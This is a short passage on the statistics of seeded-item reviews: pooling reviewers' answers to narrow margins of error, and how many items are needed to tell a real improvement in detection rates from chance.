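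A team can get a result sooner by pooling its reviewers' answers. If ten people each review ten different seeded items, the team can estimate its overall rate to within about 10 points, although the margin for each person is about 31 points. The items should also vary, because some errors are much harder to spot than others.

Testing a remedy takes more items than measuring a single rate, because both the before and after figures are uncertain. With 96 seeded items in each period and rates near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so a real improvement from 45% to 55% could easily look like chance. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 192 items in each period.
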